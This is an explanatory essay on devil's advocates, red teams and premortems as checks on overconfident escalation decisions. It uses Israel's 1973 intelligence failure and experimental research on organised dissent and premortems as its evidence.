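# Devil's advocates, red teams and premortems as checks on overconfident decisions to escalate

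## Why overconfident decisions led institutions to organise dissent

A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. Governments, armies and companies also use red teams, which attack a plan or think as an adversary would, and premortems, in which a team assumes its plan has already failed and writes down why. All three are challenge mechanisms, meaning standing rules, roles or exercises that oblige an organisation to hear the case against its prevailing view. Governments have often turned to them after a surprise attack, or after failing in a war they expected to win. Some people in AI companies and governments now believe they can compete to build advanced AI first and still avoid catastrophe, and the same mechanisms might help test that belief.

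One failure did a great deal to shape these devices: Israel's in October 1973.

### The surprise of October 1973

At about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts. On the Golan Heights, five Syrian divisions with 1,400 tanks met two under-strength Israeli brigades with 177. Along the Suez Canal, five Egyptian divisions faced 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts. Israel recovered and won militarily within three weeks. Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the intelligence failure, puts Israel's losses at 2,656 dead and 7,250 wounded.

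Israel depended heavily on early warning because reservists made up 80 percent of its army. Planners counted on at least two days' warning to call them up, and military intelligence had promised in writing in 1972 that five or six days was much more likely. The head of military intelligence gave notice at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack. He expected it at six in the evening, but it came at two in the afternoon.

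An assumption that Israelis came to call "the conception" lay behind the failure. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, described it as the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. This implied that neither country would attack while Egypt lacked that air power.

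The conception had good grounds at first. Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser, was spying for Israel, and he had reported that the new president, Anwar Sadat, wanted long-range bombers and Scud missiles before he would fight. According to Brookings, the Israelis then went further than Marwan had, reasoning that the Arab armies would not attack for years because they were bound to lose. But Sadat changed his mind. During 1973 Marwan reported that Sadat now thought his anti-aircraft missiles could protect a canal crossing and an advance of about five miles, which did not require long-range bombers. That August, the Soviet Union also delivered Scuds. The conception no longer had a basis, but the Israelis did not revise the estimate they had built on it.

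Over the next weeks officials received one sign of attack after another and found an innocent reading for each.

| Date in 1973 | Sign | How Israeli officials read it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan secretly tells Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces are in position to attack and that Egypt will probably join them | Too vague, and probably guesswork |
| 30 September | The CIA passes on a report that five Syrian divisions are ready to attack | Alarmist |
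| From 1 October | Egypt calls up reserves, cancels leave and moves ammunition to the canal | An exercise like earlier ones |
| By 3 October | Syria has 850 tanks and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries forward, against 250 and 2 in May | Fear of an Israeli attack after an air battle in September |
| 5 October | The Soviet Union flies out the families of its diplomats and advisers | Puzzling, but the probability of war remains "low" |

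None of these readings was absurd on its own. Scepticism was also reasonable, because in April Marwan had warned of war in mid-May, military intelligence had called the probability very low, and no war came. But that success then became evidence for the next estimate. On 3 October Brigadier-General Aryeh Shalev, the head of intelligence research, reminded Meir that his service had been right in May. The conception also made people look less hard for contrary evidence. Major-General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, chose not to switch on some highly sensitive listening systems that might have shown him he was mistaken.

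### What the Agranat Commission blamed and recommended

The Commission, under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, gave three reasons for the failure of warning. Intelligence officers had clung to the conception after events had made it obsolete. Zeira had assured the army that he could always give enough notice to call up the reserves, though the Commission found no grounds for this. His researchers had also misread the warnings that did arrive. Zeira's assurance did damage well beyond the intelligence branch, because commanders who relied on it had prepared no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone if the estimate proved wrong.

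The Commission recommended removing Zeira and Shalev from their intelligence posts and ending the appointment of the chief of staff, David Elazar. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because it held that a reasonable minister need not order precautions beyond those his military advisers recommend. It praised Meir for fully mobilising the reserves on the morning of the attack.

It also found a fault in the structure. Military intelligence was the only body in Israel that assessed intelligence, so the cabinet heard a single view. According to a fuller text of the findings, published as *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974), this concentration, together with the lack of an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, "played a major role" in the failure. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists the four changes the Commission wanted:

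- an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, from outside the military;
- a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry, responsible for political analysis;
- a military intelligence service that confined its research to military matters;
- an analysis unit in the Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency, which until then had only collected information.

A commission in 1963 had already proposed the first two, with little result. Most of the 1974 recommendations did not last either, which Roll attributes to organisational inertia, resistance from military intelligence and politicians' lack of interest. One lasting reform came from within the service. Zeira's successor created the Review Department, whose standing task was to argue against the service's own assessments. American intelligence, which had echoed the Israeli estimate in 1973, drew its own lessons.

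### Overconfidence, alone and in groups

Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement, or of success, than the evidence or one's own record warrants. It is most dangerous in an escalation decision, a choice to start, widen or speed up a conflict or contest at serious risk, such as going to war or accelerating an arms race. Escalation of commitment is a different problem, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they have already put much into it. For example, a government might send more troops to a losing war so that the earlier dead will not have died for nothing. A cabinet can make an overconfident escalation decision before it has suffered any losses.

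The largest public body of evidence on overconfidence among the people who advise on such decisions comes from Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They gave over 63,000 estimates of the chance that particular statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials put the chance at 90 percent, the statement was true 57 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

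Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. Somebody who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.250. Somebody who says 90 percent and is right 57 percent of the time scores about 0.354 on those answers, and would have scored about 0.245 by saying 57 percent. The average official scored 0.280, worse than answering 50 percent every time. The officials could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence reduced their accuracy by more than this knowledge improved it. These were quick answers to a survey, and a staff with weeks to study a question might do better. Still, first impressions tend to anchor later analysis, and leaders in a crisis often have little else to rely on.

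Such people may decide better or worse as a group. Friedman notes that groups with varied views can correct individual errors, while like-minded groups can drift towards more extreme positions. The events of 1973 show how conformity and deference can make a group's decisions worse. When Shalev told the meeting of 3 October that war seemed unlikely, nobody present disagreed. The Commission described Zeira as having great authority over his subordinates and being ready to act as final arbiter on intelligence, and Meir in turn relied on her generals in military matters.

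Warnings also failed to reach decision-makers. The Jordan specialist who had listened in on King Hussein's meeting concluded that war with both Egypt and Syria was coming, but Shalev called him an alarmist and would not hear him out. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, a lieutenant in the southern command twice gave his superior documents on Egypt's preparations for war, but his assessment never reached the heads of military intelligence. The director of the Mossad, who took the danger more seriously, was not invited to the meeting on 3 October.

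The classic account of overconfident group decisions is groupthink, a theory the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972. Janis argued that close-knit groups put agreement above all else when they are under stress, cut off from outside experts and led by someone who makes his preference plain. Members censor their doubts, feel invulnerable, hold crude views of the enemy and shield one another from unwelcome information, so the group examines few alternatives and neglects the risks of its preferred option. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of the theory and found none that supported its full chain of causes, symptoms and bad decisions. Some of the studies did show that directive leaders narrow discussion.

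### Two different errors

The Commission treated 1973 as a failure to see an attack coming. Critics have long thought this too kind to the politicians. JTA's *Behind the Headlines Agranat Report Seen As Whitewash of the Political Establishment* observed that the final report, released in 1975, laid no blame on political leaders, although Israelis were asking whether Meir and Dayan had held a mistaken conception of their own. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, says this conception was their confidence that the army could easily repel an invasion and counterattack. Acting on the warnings would have had serious drawbacks, particularly three weeks before an election, and the worst case did not look very bad to them. On Oren's reading, leaders less confident about the balance of forces would have taken precautions even against a "low" probability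 of war.

In 1973, Israeli intelligence underrated the danger of being attacked. If Oren is right, Israel's leaders also overrated their chance of success once the fighting began. These errors can occur separately, and a government that starts a war may make the second without the first.

War is a puzzle for theories of rational states, since both sides could usually avoid the cost of fighting by striking a bargain that reflects their relative strength. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a study of overconfidence in war, gives the long-standing explanation that states tend to overrate their chances, and adds that the bias appears to be worse in organisations and governments than in individuals. Kahneman and Renshon, writing on hawkish biases, note that wars generally occur when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent. If each side gives itself a 70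 percent chance, at least one of them is wrong. They also cite an experiment with war games in which players were too optimistic in general, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident. Because the players risked nothing real, the experiment is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is among heads of government.

Friedman found a similar excess in his surveys. He asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110 percent. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons a statement is true than reasons it is false. A leader who asks advisers whether a plan will succeed may therefore get a more optimistic answer than one who asks whether it will fail.

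Israel's invasion of Lebanon in June 1982 shows the second error in a war of choice. The defence minister, Ariel Sharon, expected a short campaign against Palestinian forces in Lebanon to shift the regional balance in Israel's favour. He expected Lebanon's Christians to be active allies and most of the population to welcome an Israeli victory. Israeli planners gave almost no thought to the Shiite Muslims, the country's largest community. The Mossad might have supplied a second opinion, but it ran the alliance with the Christian militia and, according to Brookings, became its advocate. Military intelligence was reluctant to contradict either the Mossad or Sharon, and neither agency argued against the war's main assumption.

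The reforms that followed 1973 suit the first error better, because all four of the Commission's proposals concerned who assesses the enemy. An extra intelligence agency, however independent, has no particular standing to tell a prime minister that the country's own army, plan or timetable is weaker than it looks. A decision to go to war needs such scrutiny of one's own side, and so does a decision to race for advanced AI, which rests on judgements about rivals and on the racer's confidence that it can control what it builds.

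### Five devices and four questions

Institutions have tried five main ways of organising dissent:

- In a decision group, a leader can appoint one member as devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option.
- In a premortem, the people who made a plan assume that it has failed and write down the reasons.
- A standing review office, such as Israel's Review Department, employs permanent staff to challenge an organisation's assessments.
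- In competing-team analysis, two teams judge the same question separately from the same evidence.
- In a war game, players act out a conflict or contest move by move, with some of them taking the adversary's part.

Each of these devices can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to ask separately whether it produces new objections, lowers confidence, makes beliefs more accurate, and changes decisions.

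In 1973, neither objections nor lower confidence changed the official estimate. A king, a spy and several junior officers had raised objections. Military intelligence began to doubt its own assessment on the morning of 5 October, the Commission found, but its summary that day still called war improbable.

A device that makes everyone less sure improves a group's accuracy only if the group was overconfident to begin with. Friedman gave a randomly chosen group of officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest, and 91 percent of the gain came from greater caution. They still did worse than someone who answered 50 percent to every question would have. An earlier study that Friedman cites found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious,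 so the same advice would have made those forecasts less accurate.

Finally, leaders can change a decision without changing their beliefs. After King Hussein's warning, Dayan still thought war unlikely, but he visited the Golan Heights the next day and sent tanks from a second armoured brigade to reinforce the garrison. Ten days later, those reinforcements helped to save the Israeli position there.

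## Assigning a devil's advocate within a decision group

In 1587 the Catholic Church began assigning an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by alleging that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. This official became known as the devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, writing in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), points out that the role was only one safeguard in a process that could take decades, and that the Church gave up the traditional post in 1983. Companies and governments have adopted the role for decisions they may have to make in an afternoon. It is the easiest of the five devices to set up, since any member of a group can take it on.

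### The procedure and its alternatives

Versions differ, but the full procedure has four steps:

1. Part of the group draws up a proposal and writes down the assumptions behind it.
2. The devil's advocate, who may be one member or several, criticises both. The advocate looks for false assumptions, missing evidence and ways the plan could fail, and need not offer an alternative.
3. The proposers reply, conceding some points and defending others.
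4. The proposers revise the plan, and the advocate criticises the new version, until the group has something it can accept.

Critics have a larger task in dialectical inquiry than in devil's advocacy. They reverse the proposal's main assumptions and build a complete counter-plan on the result. The group then debates the two plans and decides which assumptions it believes before choosing a course of action. In an ordinary consensus discussion, members talk until they agree, and nobody has a duty to object. Some experiments use another baseline, the "expert" approach, in which the group receives a single recommendation and nobody argues against it.

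In the summer of 1973, a devil's advocate could have challenged Israel's assumption that Egypt would not attack without long-range bombers by pointing out that, according to Israel's own best spy, Sadat no longer thought he needed them. A team using dialectical inquiry would have assumed that Egypt wanted only a few miles beyond the Suez Canal and could take them under the cover of its missiles, then planned the defence Israel would need in that case. Preparing a counter-plan takes much more work, but it gives leaders something to do if they change their minds.

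### Whether groups decide better

Most of the experiments favour organised conflict over consensus. In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus. Groups using either of the first two methods made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than consensus groups did. Dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the group's decision and more eager to keep working together.

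Three years later, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, ran a similar comparison with fast-rising middle managers. Both conflict methods again led to significantly better decisions than consensus, but this time there was no difference between the two. Managers in the conflict groups said they had re-examined their own assumptions more, but they accepted the group's decision less readily. As managers gained experience with any of the three procedures, their decisions improved, they reacted better to the process, and they needed less time.

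In this research, a "better decision" usually means that raters gave a higher score to a recommendation on a business case, and sometimes to the assumptions behind it. Nobody carries out the recommendation, so whether it would have worked is unknown. A group that has had to respond to a critic may also score higher simply because it writes a more thorough answer.

The gain may go beyond presentation. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either conflict method did significantly better than the average of their own members, which suggests that arguing drew out abilities that groups can otherwise waste. Arguing may also draw out information. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave each member of a team a clue that no other member had, so the team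 could find the best option only by pooling these clues. Teams with a devil's advocate chose better than teams in free discussion. They also had more personal conflict, which the researchers thought could make a good decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to uncover.

Knowledge was similarly scattered in Israel before the 1973 war. The specialist who had listened to King Hussein and the lieutenant who had studied Egypt's preparations each had part of the relevant information. But neither attended the decisive meeting, and a devil's advocate can draw information only from the people present.

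Researchers have disagreed for decades about which of the two conflict methods is better:

- Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using either dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.
- *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reported the opposite ranking from two experiments with a business game, one with final-year undergraduates and one with experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus, and participants liked it best.

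The way researchers set up the two methods may be part of the problem. Many early experiments used an artificial task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several cues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which participants saw the material could affect the results, and doubted that such experiments had reproduced either method properly.

Schwenk (1989), in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, statistically pooled the results of separate studies to try to settle which method works better, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same research. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies and found them still split: the experiments, mostly with students, favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies,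 with practising managers, support dialectical inquiry. Neither ranking is secure, because the two groups of studies differ in their participants, tasks and standards of proof. There is better evidence that both methods outperform consensus.

Few of these studies measured whether beliefs became more accurate. *Improving deliberation*, by Collins, describes one that comes close, a forecasting experiment by the psychologist Janet Sniezek. Groups of five undergraduates saw 14 months of sales figures for a campus shop and predicted the next month's sales. Each member made an estimate alone, and the group then revised the average by one of four methods. In the method closest to organised dissent, members thought of every reason why sales might be higher or lower than their average. This cut the forecasting error by 1.3 percent, against 0.8 percent for consensus discussion. Groups that picked their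 best forecaster and submitted that person's estimate cut the error by 7.5 percent, and would have done better if the chosen forecasters had not moved towards the group's average after the discussion. In this small experiment on a single task, groups gained much more from choosing whose judgement to trust than from listing reasons their average might be wrong.

### The critic who is playing a part

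Nemeth has long argued that an assigned critic cannot replace a sincere one. Listeners know the advocate is playing a role, so they cannot tell what the advocate really believes and have no hope of changing the advocate's mind. Nemeth thinks they therefore treat the exchange as a game. Authentic dissent, in which someone sincerely holds the minority view, makes them consider that they may be wrong.

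Nemeth and three graduate students began the first experiment on this in 1998. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose the compensation for pain and suffering from eight bands, which rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000". The researchers had picked a case in which they expected everyone to favour a low award, and every participant chose less than $150,000. The messages that participants saw from the others were prewritten. In one condition everyone agreed. In the other two, one member gave the same arguments for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate.

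Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of the position they already held. Nemeth concludes that they were convincing themselves they had been right. A cabinet might likewise come out of the exercise surer of its plan and able to say that it had heard the other side. But the difference Nemeth reports is between an assigned critic and a sincere one, so it does not establish that an assigned critic is worse than none.

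In the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a better-matched advocate would close the gap. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed in the same scripted objections each time. There were four conditions:

- a sincere dissenter;
- a devil's advocate whose own opinion the group did not know;
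- a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the majority;
- a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned argument.

Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than those in any other condition. The three kinds of advocate did not differ from one another on any measure. The last condition is the most striking, because its advocate differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked by the experimenter to make the argument. The advocate believed the argument, the group knew this, and the words were the same.

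The script strengthens both experiments because it rules out the possibility that sincere dissenters simply argue better. But it also makes the exercise less demanding than the one in the 1989 study. Participants read typed messages from a critic, whereas the managers in that study had to answer a written critique and revise a plan. Nemeth also counted thoughts and solutions, while Schweiger's team judged decisions. It is quite possible that an assigned critic is better than a cosy discussion and that a sincere critic is better still.

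An experiment in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) supports this ordering. The researchers put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed. They gave some groups of each kind a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that favours the option they already like. Devil's advocates reduced this bias, but real disagreement reduced it more.

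A leader who wants authentic dissent therefore has to find people who already disagree. The Church did this when it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, after it had dropped the devil's advocate. It invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her, then decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his critique still led to closer scrutiny of the evidence, though the outcome cannot show whether it did. Sincere dissenters also tend to become unpopular, which is one reason organisations prefer to assign the role.

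An AI model could take on the role so that no member has to bear that social burden, and researchers have begun to test this. Chiang and colleagues, in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), ran a randomised experiment with groups that received a recommendation from an AI system. A second AI model argued against either that recommendation or the group's majority. The critics that challenged the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on it. Lee and colleagues, in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), put an AI critic into groups with three senior members and one junior. Members were more satisfied with both the process and the outcome when the critic took part, and the junior members gained most. Higher satisfaction doesn't show that the decisions were better, however. If Nemeth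 is right about why people discount an assigned critic, they have at least as much reason to discount an AI that objects on request.

### Dissent when a project is already failing

The experiments closest to war and arms races concern escalation of commitment to a failing course of action. Participants usually commit money to a project, learn that it is going badly, and then decide how much more to give it. The psychologist Barry Staw established this design in 1976 with an experiment on how people respond to bad results when they are personally responsible for the original choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw's results. The tendency a devil's advocate is supposed to correct may therefore depend more on circumstances than its reputation suggests.

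In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix tested written aids rather than a live critic. Business students each played a long-standing director of a supermarket chain who had backed a discounting strategy. They wrote a paragraph in its favour and invested up to €1 million of the company's money, then learned that the strategy was performing badly. Some received only this news, some also received a list of factors the company should monitor, and some received a diagram of how such factors affect one another.

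| What came with the bad news | Average first investment | Average second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €774,000 | €624,000 |
| A list of important factors | €747,000 | €489,000 |
| A diagram of causes and effects | €760,000 | €433,000 |

Even the students without an aid invested less the second time, so "escalation" here means continuing to put large sums into a failing strategy. Students with the diagram invested about €190,000 less than those without an aid, a statistically significant difference. The list had a weaker effect, which the researchers could not reliably distinguish from the diagram's. Some impersonal information about the problem was enough to reduce the investment without anyone arguing against it.

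Schwenk proposed in 1988 that a devil's advocate could help by making decision-makers question their assumptions. According to Pala and colleagues, the experimental results gave this idea "only marginal support".

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) tested assigned and authentic dissent together in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*. Participants first stated privately how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these answers to form groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed from the start. In half of the conditions, one member played devil's advocate during the discussion, while the other groups talked without a set structure. Each group made a series of decisions, so the researchers could see whether it kept backing a losing alternative.

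In a single experiment, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate, but neither seems to have been enough alone. A plausible explanation is that the formal role makes it acceptable to argue, while real disagreement supplies an argument that somebody believes. If so, appointing a devil's advocate in a cabinet of like-minded ministers would probably do little. The combination needs testing in other groups before anyone relies on it.

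It is also unclear how dissent would reduce escalation. The 2002 experiment showed that dissent makes a group's search for information less one-sided. But Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found in three experiments that people responsible for a failing investment were no more biased in their search than people who were not responsible, contrary to a well-known 1987 study. If biased search does not drive escalation, correcting it will do little to stop it. Advice can also increase escalation, because experts who report on a project often lean towards continuing it, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt found in three later experiments that decision-makers in such situations tend to act on the expert advice they receive.

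Other research suggests that changing the terms of the decision works better than supplying more arguments. Simonson and Staw compared six techniques in 1992, which Pala and colleagues summarise. Making people list the advantages and disadvantages of every option before they decided did not reduce further investment, although such a list is much of what a devil's advocate aims to produce. Three other techniques did reduce it:

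- setting minimum targets, with a change of policy if the project missed them;
- easing people's worry about having to justify themselves;
- telling people that others would evaluate how they had decided.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), ran experiments with senior executives, who showed a strong bias towards keeping failing products alive. Better information did not help much, and neither did stopping rules the executives had set themselves at launch. Stopping rules that others had set in advance worked better, as did handing the decision to a new person, but nothing removed the bias completely. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested advice of this kind in a working organisation and found conditional support for having someone other than the person who started a project review it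 later.

Investing less is not always the better choice, because some projects recover after early losses and nobody knows which ones will when the decision is made. Greitemeyer's team discussed how rational their groups' behaviour was. These experiments show that dissent can change a decision, but a government would also want to know whether dissent tends to stop the wars that should be stopped.

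### From student groups to cabinets

When a minister ignores a critic, a historian can rarely tell whether the argument was weak or the critic had no standing. Laboratory experiments can separate the two. Nemeth held the argument constant and changed only its source, so the difference in response must have come from how people listened. Older and more senior people probably listen in the same way. Managers and other employees have responded to organised dissent much as students have, and Boulding's senior executives were no less prone to escalation than anybody else.

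The greater weakness is that most of the experimental groups have no leader. Fjermestad observes that leadership is clearly at work in the case and field studies but missing from the experiments. A student who plays devil's advocate risks irritating a classmate, while an official may be contradicting the person who decides on promotions. That person also chooses the advocate, sets the time for objections and decides whether anybody has to answer them. In October 1973 nobody at Meir's meeting disagreed with the estimate that war was unlikely, and an experiment among equals cannot show how much an assigned critic would have helped.

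Leaders also have reasons to persist that students lack. In Simonson and Staw's experiment, people who expected others to judge them by the results of their first decision became more committed to it. Voters judge governments largely by results. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that observers saw people who stuck with a failing course as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29 percent more money. A prime minister who accepts all of the devil's advocate's points may still see a political advantage in carrying on.

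The tasks also differ from a cabinet's. A business case supplies the evidence, while a cabinet works with secret and incomplete reports about an enemy who may be trying to deceive it. The investment experiments begin after something has gone wrong, so they are relevant to sending more troops to a losing war, but much less so to a government that has lost nothing yet and feels sure of winning. The strategy cases are closer to that government's situation, but researchers mostly rated the plan, and a well-argued plan can still rest on an inflated estimate of the chance of success.

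The lower acceptance that Schweiger's team found among managers could do much more harm in a cabinet than in a student group. Ministers may have to carry out a disputed decision together for years, whereas a student group breaks up when the session ends, and any resentment from the argument ends too.

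## Premortems and what they change

A devil's advocate has to contradict colleagues who are defending a plan, and often becomes unpopular for it. In a premortem, the whole team shares the task of criticizing the plan, including the people who wrote it. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise with his colleagues. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) presented it to managers as the opposite of a postmortem, because the team looks for causes of failure while it can still change the plan.

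### Klein's procedure

The exercise usually takes place early in a project and has five steps:

1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For several minutes, team members work alone and write down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves.
4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason, and they go round until the list is complete.
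5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem, the leader asks the team to assume that the plan has failed and to explain what went wrong, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary review. Explaining a future event as though it had already happened is called prospective hindsight. Because the team assumes failure, its members need not argue about how likely it is.

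Practitioners have added details to the method. EFCOG, an association of contractors at American nuclear sites, recommends in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* making the failure vivid, with lawsuits, dismissals and colleagues who avoid one another's eyes in the street. The silent writing can last 20 minutes. The team should include a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, and its members work out a response to each risk together before they leave. In some versions, the team rereads the list of risks every three or four months.

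In early October 1973, an Israeli leader could have asked a meeting to imagine that it was the end of the month, that Egypt and Syria had attacked, and that the regular troops had failed to hold either front. An officer could then have replied that the army had no detailed plan for fighting on both fronts without its reserves. The officer would not have had to claim that an attack was likely, a point military intelligence refused to debate.

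### Why people might speak more freely

According to McKinsey Quarterly's advice on premortems, teams are usually most harmonious when a project begins, and anyone who raises problems then can look obstructive or disloyal. Many people hold back even when the leader asks for honest criticism.

Klein has demonstrated this on his own students. McDermott (2023) recalls a class on premortems that Klein taught at a conference in Orlando in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda, then asked for questions or comments about the plan. Nobody spoke, although they had come to learn how to criticise plans and only a workshop timetable was at stake. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

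Once the leader has declared the plan a failure, a member who names a flaw is doing what the leader asked, and a sharp observation earns credit. In open discussion the most talkative members tend to set the direction, but people who have already written an answer privately have something of their own to contribute. Reading out one reason at a time keeps the first speaker from using up everyone else's.

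Klein describes a premortem on software for planners of military air campaigns. A man who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and by Klein's account the project was highly successful. A success story from the method's inventor is weak evidence that the method works in general, but this one shows how people in the same room can each know part of a solution without mentioning it.

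The protection is incomplete, however. Members write in private but read their reasons aloud, sometimes in front of their superiors. In Klein's version, the project manager also decides what to do with the list. Koller and Lovallo, who advise companies on the method, think neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session.

Nemeth's objection to assigned critics may also apply to premortems. Everybody has the job of disagreeing, so listeners may wonder which of the listed faults the speakers take seriously. But members choose their own reasons, and nobody has to argue a case they reject. An experiment comparing premortems with sincere dissent would help settle this.

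### More reasons or better ones

Advocates of the premortem often say that it improves foresight by 30 percent. Klein takes the figure from 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he says found that prospective hindsight increases the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But according to Collins in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons.

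Someone who would have listed ten reasons would therefore list about thirteen. The extra three might include the one that matters, or they might add nothing useful.

Klein's wording has nonetheless spread. EFCOG tells nuclear contractors that imagining failure increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30 percent. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeats both the figure and the word "correctly". Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who recommend premortems for national security strategy, make the more careful claim that people generally find it easier to think of plausible reasons for an event if they imagine that it has already occurred.

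Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) provide better evidence about quality in *How to catch a black swan*. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo and recommend changes. The torpedo already had a contact fuse, which sets off the charge on impact, and the plan added a proximity fuse, which sets it off near the target. The scenario came from a historical case, so the researchers knew what had actually gone wrong.

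A panel of senior academics then judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. They counted a risk as high-quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility, and they scored the proposed changes for creativity and usefulness. According to Collins, premortem teams found more high-quality risks and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at finding "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks that people had missed in the historical case.

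This is the best evidence that a premortem can lead people to the right reasons as well as more reasons. But 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams. Gallop's dissertation on the experiment, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it was not superior in all of them. The panel also looked for the true cause anywhere on a team's list, so a team could pass even if it gave the fatal flaw no more attention than the trivial ones.

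Brainstorming may be a weak standard of comparison for premortems. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared premortems with a more similar method, worst-case analysis, in which people imagine the worst that could happen to a plan. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In another, 82 people worked alone or in groups on a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did a premortem gave more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a team might gain from using both.

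The null result is probably more relevant to a cabinet, since those participants were judging a plan their own group had made. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, and with 72 people the researchers could easily have missed a modest advantage.

The Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina has a much longer record from real projects. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) reviewed 39 premortems that teams held there over almost eight years. The teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 in a session of about three hours. Project teams entered 425 risks in their formal registers, of which 313 (74 percent) came from premortems and the rest from later part-by-part reviews of each project.

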